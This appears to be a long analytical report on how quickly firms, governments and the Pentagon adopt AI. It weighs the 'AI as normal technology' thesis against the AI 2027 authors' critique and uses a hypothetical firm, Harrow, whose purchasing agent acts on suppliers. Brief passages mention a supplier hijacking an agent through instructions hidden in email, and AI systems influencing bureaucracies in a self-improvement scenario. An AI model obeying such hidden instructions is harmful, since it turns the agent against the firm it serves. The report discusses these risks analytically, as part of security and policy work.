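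The keynote also contains a better argument for approval lag than the original essay does. Narayanan's team measured the reliability of AI agents separately from their capability. A firm can use an agent that is right 70% of the time if it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, but can hardly use it unsupervised if it might fail unpredictably on any task. The team also measured whether agents cope with small changes in their surroundings, whether they detect their own failures, and whether people can recover from those failures. Over roughly two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concluded that for now an agent can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work, or run without people, in any combination of two but not all three.

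If he is right, Harrow will keep the director's signature on large orders out of self-interest, since it can't risk an agent occasionally buying the wrong foundry's output. But an attacker can often tolerate failure. If an agent breaks into a supplier's computers on 70% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Real attempts won't be fully independent, because a failed one might alert the victim, but the attacker still needs far less reliability than a hospital does.

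In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The founders maintain the view's central claim that human and organizational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. They distance themselves both from people who expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck and from people who want to shield existing institutions from change. They plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

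The founders have done the most to document these delays, but they are also trying, for good reasons, to reduce some of them. Although they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, they want to find out, for example, whether drug testing could be faster. A reform that brings useful AI into hospitals sooner may well bring it into Harrow's purchasing department sooner too.

Some of the disagreement has little to do with superintelligence. Watters (2026) objected to the framing in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a university series on AI in education. By contrast, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) described people's adoption of generative AI as so normal that it is boring, in remarks from a panel of historians.

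### The AI Futures Project's reply

The most detailed critique of the essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, appeared within five months. It came from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. The critique disputes six of the essay's theses, including that AI diffuses slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that people can control AI without aligning it. It also argues against setting some risks aside as speculative and against declining to prepare for risks that are not yet close.

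On diffusion, its main objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Its first example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In 2025 Grok's developer released an update that the AI Futures Project describes as untested, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The developer took it down briefly, and after it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The delay before releasing updates was close to zero, and the embarrassment doesn't seem to have lengthened it much.

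The second objection is that people can use general-purpose models at work without their institution's approval. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, sign a contract, hire technicians to connect the software and train its doctors, whereas a doctor can get a second opinion from ChatGPT by typing in the treatment plan. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also suggests that AI may have helped to set American tariffs in 2025, because the formula resembled what several chatbots recommended. The government denied this, and the resemblance is weak evidence. But the example shows why hours of use can be a misleading measure of AI's influence, since one official could have got the formula in a single session.

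Then there is the question of whose adoption matters. In the group's scenario, most of the important effects run through three kinds of organization:

- **AI companies.** They face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and use their own latest models at once. If AI speeds up their research, they get more capable systems long before the rest of the economy has digested the old ones.
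- **Governments, especially politicians and their staff.** In a survey of government employees, 51% said they used AI daily or several times a week. Officials who use AI could also loosen the rules that slow its adoption.
- **Armed forces.** The American Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than the scenario had assumed.

The group concedes that adoption is harder in factories, particularly where AI needs robots and rebuilt production lines. It thinks AI will help overcome these barriers too, and that superintelligent systems could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. It also doubts that learning from the real world must be slow. Human teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may reflect how inefficiently past AI learned from data. These arguments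 rest on a forecast that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and anyone who accepts it will consider the essay's examples outdated.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer their critics point by point because they thought the two sides start from different worldviews and would talk past each other. They did answer on the speed of diffusion, arguing in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT got its first "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. Surveys of doctors' use of AI count mundane jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. In one by the American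 Medical Association, about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

They concede that instant access removes one old source of delay, and they think it has probably made diffusion slightly faster. On self-improvement, they reply that an AI system cannot remove bottlenecks outside itself by improving its own design. In a footnote, they add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives.

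### The average and the fastest few

Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about the average organization. Most of the AI Futures Project's figures count people who have used AI at all, and most of those people were asking for advice. A doctor who consults a chatbot has skipped the hospital's entry lag, but the doctor still makes the decisions, at human speed. To act directly against a rival, an embedded AI system needs a budget, logins and permission, and an employee with a private ChatGPT account can supply little of that. The military contracts are evidence that the armed forces were buying AI, which is only the beginning of entry lag.

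But the AI Futures Project's central point survives, because "deployment is not diffusion" is an answer about typical users and the objection was about the most aggressive ones. The odds of finding a fast adopter rise quickly with the number of rivals. Suppose that each of n rivals has a working, well-connected system with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

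1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 20 rivals independently has a 5% chance of being an adopter, the chance that at least one is an adopter is about 64%. With 50 rivals it is about 92%. A survey of the industry would still correctly find that 95% of firms had barely started. A contest between two such systems requires at least two adopters, and the chance of that among 20 rivals is about 26%. Real firms copy one another and face the same regulators, so adopters will cluster more than this model allows. For a given average adoption rate, clustering makes it less likely that an industry has any adopter at all, but more likely that an adopter has a well-equipped opponent.

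The average lag is a better guide to conflicts that involve a whole economy, such as a contest to outproduce an enemy, since both sides of the debate agree that factories are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about external bottlenecks applies much less to a cyberattack, which doesn't have to wait for a clinical trial or a production line. They accept elsewhere that attackers can skip the slow process of organizational adoption.

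Slow average adoption is also a reason to doubt that delays act as a brake. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often favours defenders, who can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker finds them. Yet many defenders are ordinary organizations, such as hospitals, water companies and Harrow's small foundry, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that such organizations adopt AI slowly. Attack would then advance at the pace of the quickest adopters and defence at the pace of typical ones, so a longer average lag would widen the gap between them.

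A few fast defenders can narrow the gap again. Google has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software, and a flaw it finds can be repaired for everyone who uses the program, including organizations that have never bought an AI system. They still have to install the repair, so if the foundry puts off its software updates until the quiet week in August, it stays exposed until then.

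## How quickly are firms putting AI to work?

By the US government's count, about a quarter of American firms were using AI in the autumn of 2026. Other surveys that year found shares of more than two-thirds and nearly nine in ten. All of these figures count firms that use AI in some way, but conflict between AI systems depends on the much smaller group of firms whose systems can take actions that affect a supplier, a customer or a competitor.

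### The Census Bureau, Gallup and McKinsey

The government's figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Census Bureau sends it to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, rotating through a sample of 1.2 million so that each business gets it once every twelve weeks. The main AI question is whether the business used AI in the previous two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the answers, 17.3% of businesses said yes in early November 2025 and 24.6% did in the two weeks to October 4, 2026. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, put the response rate over one recent winter at around 10%. That still meant 117,000 businesses, but even a sample that large could understate AI use if firms that use AI are less likely to reply.

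The Bureau has also changed the question twice, as the programmer Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", so a firm that only drafted e-mails with a chatbot could answer no. It then asked about AI used in "any of its business functions". The share of companies with 250 or more employees answering yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in February 2026, probably mostly because of the new wording. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and added a note that this used to be called AI. *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses were then unsure whether they used it, although nobody has shown that the new name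 caused the rise in unsure answers. The figure of a quarter comes from the last round before the name changed.

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, an ongoing online survey of a random sample of working American adults, measures AI use by employees rather than by firms. In August 2026, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily.

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. *The State of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten said their organization regularly used AI in at least one department. But only 37% thought AI had added anything to operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of AI-using organizations that had gone beyond experiments and pilots rose from 38% to 44%.

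### Why the figures disagree

Imagine an economy with ten firms. Nine have ten employees each and don't use AI. The tenth has 910 employees, and a third of them use it. The adoption rate is 10% if pollsters count firms, 91% if they weight each firm by its headcount, and about 30% if they count the workers who use AI.

This explains much of the spread in the real figures. Bonney and colleagues' full paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, puts AI use at 18% of firms in the winter of 2025–26, but at 32% when larger firms count for more. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) discusses a Federal Reserve comparison of three measures from the end of 2025: 18% in the Census survey, 41% in a survey of workers, and 78% in an Atlanta Fed survey that weights firms by headcount. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* also attributes the gap between firm surveys mostly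 to measurement.

McKinsey's respondents are also unusual in that 36% of them work for organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, showing that 55.9% of its American customers paid for an AI product in September 2026. These records are biased too, since they omit free tools and don't show whether anyone used the paid ones.

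The 37% is the share of respondents who believe AI helped profits, not an adoption rate. Firms can prepare for years before their measured results improve, as the productivity J-curve suggests. The figure is also a poor guide to danger. If Harrow's AI system cornered the foundry's output and the rest of the company carried on as before, the accountants might not notice any effect for a year.

For the speed of adoption, the Census series since November 2025 is the best American source, because the question stayed the same for eleven months. Under the logistic curve that Griliches used for hybrid corn, the odds of adoption (users divided by non-users) grow at a constant rate q. Between the two Census readings, which are 0.88 years apart,

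q = [ln(0.246/0.754) − ln(0.173/0.827)] / 0.88 ≈ 0.5 per year.

At that rate, half of American firms would be using AI by about the end of 2028. This projection assumes that adoption follows a logistic curve, which two readings can't show, and that every firm eventually adopts AI. Even so, the projected rise would be faster than that of electric motors, which took two decades to go from under 5% of factory power to just over 50%. The comparison exaggerates AI's relative speed, because factory owners had to buy motors to be counted, while a firm today counts if one employee has used a chatbot to shorten a letter.

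### From asking a chatbot to acting on a supplier

Firms use AI at roughly three levels. At the first, staff consult it and decide for themselves what to do with the answer. At the second, the firm builds it into a routine, such as sorting every incoming invoice, so that it runs without anyone having to ask. At the third, the firm lets it act on outsiders by placing orders, rejecting claims or changing prices. The first two can make a firm more efficient, which may hurt rivals, but only the third lets an AI system act against a rival without a person carrying out the action.

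In 2026, firms still used AI mostly for consultation. Among the AI-using businesses that Bonney and colleagues studied, 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. The most common use of generative AI was writing or editing, at 85%, followed by looking for information or technical help, at 50%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment.

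There is less evidence that firms have rebuilt their routines around AI. McKinsey's "high performers" are the 6% of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and significant value. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organizations had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with only a quarter of the other respondents. In Gallup's May survey, 14% of employees at organizations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

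None of these surveys measures how many firms let AI act on outsiders. The closest figures are from McKinsey and cover agents that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. McKinsey found that 12% of respondents' organizations had reached what it calls the scaling phase with agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. These departments mostly serve the rest of the firm. The figure was lower in every department that deals mainly with outsiders, including sales, customer service and supply chain management.

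Fewer than one in ten of the organizations in McKinsey's survey used agents at scale in any given outward-facing department. That figure is too high as a measure of the third level if many of the agents in sales departments only draft messages for people to send, which fits what Reid and colleagues heard from companies. But it also leaves out pilots, which makes it too low for judging conflict, since a single agent on trial with one login and a budget could buy up a foundry's output.

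Harrow's purchasing agent would have been unusually early anyway. Bonney and colleagues found that firms were least likely to use AI in sourcing, production and distribution, while 52% of adopters used it in sales and marketing. But advanced manufacturers that deploy agents at scale tend to use them in supply chains and on the factory floor, according to Tinkoff and colleagues.

The use of agents is also growing unevenly. The share of organizations scaling agents somewhere in the business rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with at least $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. If this continues, more large customers will have agents while their smaller suppliers, such as foundries, do not.

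### What takes the time

There is little published data on how long each step of AI adoption takes inside a firm. Most surveys record whether a firm uses AI, but not how long steps such as legal review of the contract took.

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months, which gives an indirect measure of how quickly they adopt it. In a comparison of adoption measures, the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that around 9% expected to use AI at the start of 2025, and that actual use had reached that level by the end of June. In spring 2026 about 22% expected to be using it by the autumn, and actual use passed that level. Six months therefore seems to be enough for firms as a group to do what they planned, though the firms that adopted AI were not necessarily the ones that had expected to, and much of what they planned may have been only a chatbot subscription.

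An agent that can place orders takes more work to deploy. Harrow's security team has to find out what the agent can read, where the data goes, and whether a supplier could hijack the agent with instructions hidden in an email. Someone has to do the tedious work of sorting out data permissions, because old shared folders are often open to people who should never have had access, and an agent will find files that no employee bothered to look for. The lawyers decide whether the system may handle personal data, and then negotiate the contract. Then programmers connect the agent to a stock database that may be twenty years old, and buyers learn to check its work.

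Several of these steps can overlap. Suppose a six-week security review and a four-week legal review run side by side. Negotiating the contract then takes three weeks and connecting the software takes ten, with the buyers doing four weeks of training during the connection work. The steps add up to 27 weeks, but Harrow finishes in 19. If the lawyers worked twice as fast, Harrow would save only a week and a half, all of it on the contract, because the legal review already ends before the security review. If the programmers worked twice as fast, Harrow would save five weeks.

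These durations are invented, but they show why AI that writes software could shorten entry lag more than AI that reads contracts. Some firms already avoid part of the process. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. A firm that builds its own tool has no new vendor to vet or contract to negotiate, but it still needs the security review.

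Employees may not use AI even after their organization has finished these steps. Gallup found that 49% of employees said their organization had integrated AI, but 32% used it at least a few times a week. Employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI use were 1.7 times as likely to be frequent users. Managers' support may increase use, or managers may be more supportive in teams where AI is already useful.

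### Employees who don't wait for approval

Staff can skip all of this by using a chatbot on their own account. The available surveys don't directly measure how common this is, but some of their figures set limits. If 53% of employees use AI at work and 49% say their organization has integrated it, then between 4% and 51% use it in an organization that, as far as they know, hasn't integrated it.

The figures from the end of 2025 give a somewhat tighter minimum. About 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, while the firms that reported using AI employed about 32% of workers. Even if everyone at those firms used it, 9% of workers must have used it at firms that didn't report using AI. This estimate is rough because the two surveys cover slightly different groups of workers, and the true figure is probably higher because many people at AI-using firms don't use it.

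Only 26% of employees told Gallup that their organization had communicated a clear plan for AI, so much of employees' AI use probably breaks no rule because nobody has approved or forbidden it. Headquarters may not know about it either, since Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that larger businesses were much more likely than smaller ones to be unsure how far they used AI and how many of their staff did.

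When an employee uses AI privately, whether the firm has adopted it depends on how much authority the employee lends it. *How to Think About Technology* points out that when superiors impose a tool, the managers make the adoption decision. An employee with a private chatbot has made that decision alone, and the firm has given the chatbot no authority. But suppose a Harrow buyer may place orders of up to $20,000 and starts ordering whatever the chatbot recommends. The firm's behaviour changes, although no AI system appears in its records. The buyer is still only consulting the chatbot, and its recommendations become orders only as fast as the buyer can type them.

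The case is different if the buyer gives an agent the password to the ordering system. The agent then has the buyer's full authority, with no security review and no log that separates its orders from the buyer's. Harrow now has, for practical purposes, an embedded AI system, and the entry lag was one afternoon. None of the surveys above would detect this, though it is probably much rarer than private chatbot use, because security software may flag the unusual logins and an employee who gets caught could lose their job.

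Private use also speeds up official adoption later. When Harrow buys a system, many of its buyers will already know how to write instructions for one and where it tends to go wrong.

### Fast and slow industries

In Gallup's August survey, 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. Industries rank similarly in the Census data, with manufacturing, retail and wholesale trade behind. Between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance were already using AI in the winter of 2025–26. AI developers, which work with their own newest models, adopt AI even faster.

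Britain looks much the same. The government's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* is based on 3,503 telephone interviews with businesses between January and April. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that use doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, and reached 45% in real estate. The ONS found about 35% in June among firms with ten or more employees, and The Next Web, using the same data, put information and communication firms at almost 60%. More firms in the ONS survey were using AI, but the average number of AI technologies each one used had hardly changed since 2023.

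In the autumn of 2026, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than firms in general. This is surprising because Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow where errors can kill, but the two are consistent if most of these businesses use AI for paperwork. A dental practice that drafts its appointment letters with a chatbot counts as a user, and so does a hospital whose AI system adjusts drug doses.

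Finance may deserve more attention than its share of AI users suggests. Banks and trading firms already do much of their business through computers, so an AI agent with the right permissions can move money without waiting for anything to be manufactured. Pump makers adopt AI more slowly, and their actions take longer to do damage.

### What adoption surveys leave out

A firm's answer to the Census question is almost no guide to how much authority its AI systems hold. The examples printed with the October 2026 question range from data analysis to customer-service agents and pricing, and a firm using AI for any of them would answer yes. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, also distinguish between using AI tools and delegating economically meaningful decisions to them. They note that there are not yet comparable worldwide data on delegated tasks or on how often people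 override AI.

Even McKinsey's figures on agents don't show whether firms let AI act without human approval, because an agent that carries out several steps on its own may still need a person to approve the last one. The high performers, who use agents the most, are also more likely than others to have worked out when a person must check the output. Heavy use and human approval can evidently coexist, at least for now, but a rule that someone must check an answer for accuracy doesn't show who can commit the firm's money.

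The surveys would also miss the change that matters most here, which is firms letting AI systems do more without human approval. If Harrow raised the limit on its agent's unsigned orders from $1,000 to $1 million, its answers to the Census Bureau and McKinsey would stay the same. To detect the change, pollsters would have to ask for the largest order an AI system can place without a signature and how many unsigned orders it placed last month.

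## How quickly are states and armed forces putting AI to work?

Firms rarely publish how long they take to buy, authorize and connect an AI system. The American armed forces are better documented, because government auditors examine their purchases every year and trade reporters closely follow their software. Their speed depends heavily on what they buy. A major weapon takes about twelve years to reach the troops, whereas ChatGPT went from announcement to a working military login in less than seven months.

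### Five gates

An American military AI system needs a budget, a contract, tests, a security authorization and clearance for each network it will run on. Congress controls the budget. The Pentagon's plans for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems (Lugo and Davis, 2026, *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*). But officials plan budgets well ahead, so an office that finds a useful tool in spring may have no money for it until the next fiscal year.

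Before signing a contract, buyers who use the Pentagon's software route write separate strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support. Lugo and Davis list 20 instructions and guides that these buyers may have to consult. The tests that follow include six phases for cybersecurity alone, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Testers start by reading the security requirements and finish with a realistic cyberattack on a trained unit using the system.

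Security authorization is usually the bottleneck, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. This authorization, called an *authority to operate*, is a senior official's formal acceptance of the risk of running a particular system for a particular mission. It covers people and procedures as well as software, so a unit that wants to use the same program for a different mission currently needs a separate authorization. The government's catalogue contains over 1,000 possible security requirements, and several hundred apply to most military systems.

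Carroll describes a hypothetical but realistic purchase of a swarm of commercial AI drones for the Air Force, Army and Navy. The manager first has to find an official who can authorize the system, and there is no directory. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen such officials. The right one might be the Air Force official for aircraft, because drones fly, or the Army official for security forces, because the swarm would defend bases. One real program found a backlog of more than a year. If the drones use raw intelligence data, the intelligence agencies have to authorize them too. The copy of the system that the contractor uses to test updates also needs its own authorization. The officials are held responsible for security breaches but not for delays, so they have little reason to hurry.

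The Pentagon sorts cloud services by "impact level". Clearance at level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, while secret and top-secret networks require further clearance. The Army has an additional problem because its computing ranges from office networks to field devices with no connection. The naval officer Courtney (2026) points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that a system authorized for the office needs a separate assessment for the field.

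### Twelve years for a weapon

GAO's July 2026 assessment covers 75 major weapon programs. The 43 that had reached initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it, took an average of 132 months from the start of the program. Another 17 had not yet reached it and were expected to take an average of 149 months. The remaining 15 had no date to report or kept it secret. These figures are total durations, not delays beyond a planned date. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on December 3, 2026, also puts the average at 12 years, too slow to keep pace with rapidly advancing technology.

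Twelve years is a poor forecast for AI, however. Engineers have to design a frigate and a shipyard has to build it before anyone learns how well it sails, whereas a commercial AI model already works when the Pentagon buys it, and another copy costs almost nothing to make. Buyers can also start with a small useful version and improve it. GAO's *Defense Software Acquisitions* (2023) contrasts this iterative method, which aims to give users working software in less than a year, with the older practice of finishing each stage before starting the next, which could take more than ten years.

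Since 2020, the Pentagon has had a purchasing route for software developed in stages. The rules appear in *Software Acquisition*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains military buyers. A program must show that its software works in operational use within a year of first committing money to develop it, and then deliver new capabilities at least once a year. Programs on this route are exempt from the rules for major weapon programs, regardless of cost.

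Few large programs took this route at first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meeting the Software Challenge* reports that only one of the 53 software-heavy weapon programs GAO examined in 2024 reported using it, and that program later stopped using it. In March 2025 the secretary of defense made it the preferred route for all weapon software.

Software can still take as long to build as a warship. The Air Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites, before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. GAO had found in 2019 that the developers weren't acting on users' feedback, so unresolved problems kept accumulating.

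AI also creates problems that the software route was not designed to handle. Lugo and Davis took two hypothetical programs, one with AI and one without, through the planning phase and checked what guidance staff would find at each step. The guidance was adequate on cybersecurity and delivering software in stages, but weak or missing on where training data comes from, when to retrain a model, and what to do as its performance drifts. Each program office therefore has to work these out itself, which probably takes extra time, especially when a model changes.

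### The 30-day rule

On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". The strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, requires officials to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. It makes the ability to do this a main criterion for buying models. The memo also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

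Other parts of the memo also target delay. Offices that refuse a data request from the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office have seven days to justify the refusal. New AI contracts must permit "any lawful use", which removes one subject of negotiation. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", though it isn't clear whether he means the alignment of AI systems or of the offices involved.

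The board can't abolish security authorization, since federal law requires agencies to protect their systems and only a government official can accept the risk. But much of the delay that Carroll describes has no basis in statute. Each authorizing official may have different forms, unpublished expectations and a web portal that outsiders can't enter. A cybersecurity firm that reviewed 20 of its own federal projects found that the projects took up to 36 months and that more than half lost time waiting for credentials or portal access. The board could presumably waive many of these hurdles. Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after a program has run into them.

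Congress is meanwhile adding requirements that the board can't waive. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 orders a department-wide policy on AI security, a framework of security standards for AI technologies, and a team to set testing procedures for models. In April 2025 the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, spoke of "blowing up" the authority to operate and replacing it with a fast track that used AI tools (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Acting Pentagon CIO Signing Off on New, Faster Cyber Rules for Contractors*), but sixteen months later Carroll still found authorization a major impediment.

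According to Courtney, authorization usually takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied, so a 30-day limit would be a large change. If a developer releases a new version every R months and authorization takes A months from the day of release, the newest version soldiers can use is always between A and A + R months old. When R is three and A is six, soldiers use models that are six to nine months old. Cutting A to one month reduces that to one to four months.

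To meet the limit, the Pentagon would have to authorize a supplier's whole service once and give each new version only a light check, since it can hardly do the same review six times faster. Updates would then be close to automatic, which would remove most of the update lag but give testers less chance to notice that a new version behaves differently.

### ChatGPT's 203 days

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial chatbots to about three million troops, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was available first, and officials said others would soon follow. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the Pentagon announced on February 9, 2026, that ChatGPT would join the platform, and that it went live on August 31, 203 days later, along with a version of Elon Musk's Grok. OpenAI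 had expected a launch in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that months of security testing preceded the launch.

The 203 days can't fairly be compared with the 30-day rule, which is about new models. ChatGPT was its supplier's first product on the platform, and the Pentagon had to approve a whole service that later versions can reuse. But the announcement is a late date from which to measure the delay. OpenAI had won a Pentagon contract in June 2025, more than 14 months before ChatGPT went live, although that contract was for prototypes and not for GenAI.mil.

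Delays in model updates are harder to measure. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for official figures on authorization times and found none for the whole process or any stage of it. The January memo requires monthly reports on how quickly its main projects deploy AI, but these go to senior officials. The remaining evidence is mostly testimony. A former intelligence officer described fixes for known faults that "were sitting on the shelf" awaiting authorization, and believed that civilians had died because of the software. That belief is hard to check, but the account shows that urgent repairs to a system already in use can be delayed for a long time.

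### Two million users and few connections

People adopted GenAI.mil quickly once it opened. At the start of 2025, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. By early July 2026, the platform alone had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

Officials gave conflicting figures for GenAI.mil in September. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). That same week, the Pentagon's top AI officer reported more than two million users in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Weekly users can't exceed total users, so Mazol was probably repeating the July count.

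Mazol also estimated that about half a million people used generative AI nearly every day. That is about a sixth of the department's workforce, almost the same as the 16% of American employees who told Gallup they used AI daily at work. By this measure, the armed forces had caught up with the civilian economy in less than a year.

Use of GenAI.mil was shallower than one might infer from the numbers. One of several officials who spoke to Vincent in September said that at home, with a private subscription to Claude, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official could not connect other software to GenAI.mil, build agents on it or use it inside an e-mail inbox.

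The remark about agents is hard to reconcile with other reports. Earlier in the year, a senior official said that staff had created 100,000 agents with GenAI.mil. On July 23, members of the platform's task force taught Pacific Fleet sailors in Hawaii how to build them. The same task force has been streamlining procedures for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*.

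The most likely explanation is that people use the word "agent" for different things. In a training course, a saved set of instructions that helps fill in travel forms may count as an agent, even though it can't do anything outside the chat window. The official seems to have wanted software that reads messages and operates other programs, which would need connections the platform did not offer. Access may also have varied between offices, or the official may not have known what was available.

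For a conflict between AI systems, what the AI is connected to matters more than its two million users. An officer who plans a supply route with Gemini still has to send the order. But Agent Network, one of the main projects in the Pentagon's January strategy, is to develop agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Officials also plan to put commercial models on the secret and top-secret networks. A lack of computing power may hold these plans back, and a board can't waive a chip shortage as it can a rule. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, warned in September that neither the Pentagon nor industry had enough computing power.

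### Maven since 2017

Project Maven shows how long the Pentagon can take to move from first using AI to using it routinely. Deputy Secretary Robert Work set up the project in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Analysts were using its first algorithms in the field by the end of that year. Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested, and other companies continued the work. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from many sources and helps staff find targets and plan operations. The system had about 20,000 users in spring 2025 and, according to Harper's reporting, more than 100,000 by September 2026.

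Maven reached its first few teams in about eight months, but wide use took another eight or nine years. Comin and Mestieri found the same gap between a technology's arrival and its intensity of use in whole countries. The delay also fits Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, since the Pentagon could always afford the software but had to change how intelligence and operations staff worked. A few analysts were already using Maven in operations against the Islamic State in 2018, when its user numbers would have made the threat from it seem negligible.

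### Removing Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a rare case in which exit lag, the time an organization takes to stop using an AI system, can be measured. Anthropic's model Claude was already deeply embedded in the systems of the military and other contractors. Anthropic wanted contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for all lawful purposes. Around the beginning of March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from all national security systems.

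On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Claude to other suppliers and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Moving that share took a little over six months, about as long as it took to get ChatGPT onto one unclassified platform. On Michael's schedule, the whole move would take about seven months.

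Michael's 90% is a rough figure from an official who had reason to present the change as a success, and he didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. The remaining 10% may also be the hardest to move. The order came from the top and other companies were eager to supply a replacement, so an ordinary exit would probably take longer. Michael thought the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model.

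The courts did little to change the pace. In late August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's actions were illegal, but the removal continued, partly because a second designation under a different law remained in force. On September 25 an appeals court upheld that designation two to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

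The Pentagon could keep using Claude during the six-month phase-out because it objected to a contract, not to anything Claude had done. If an enemy had found a way to corrupt the model's advice, officials would have had to choose between switching it off at once without a replacement and relying on it for months while knowing it was unsafe.

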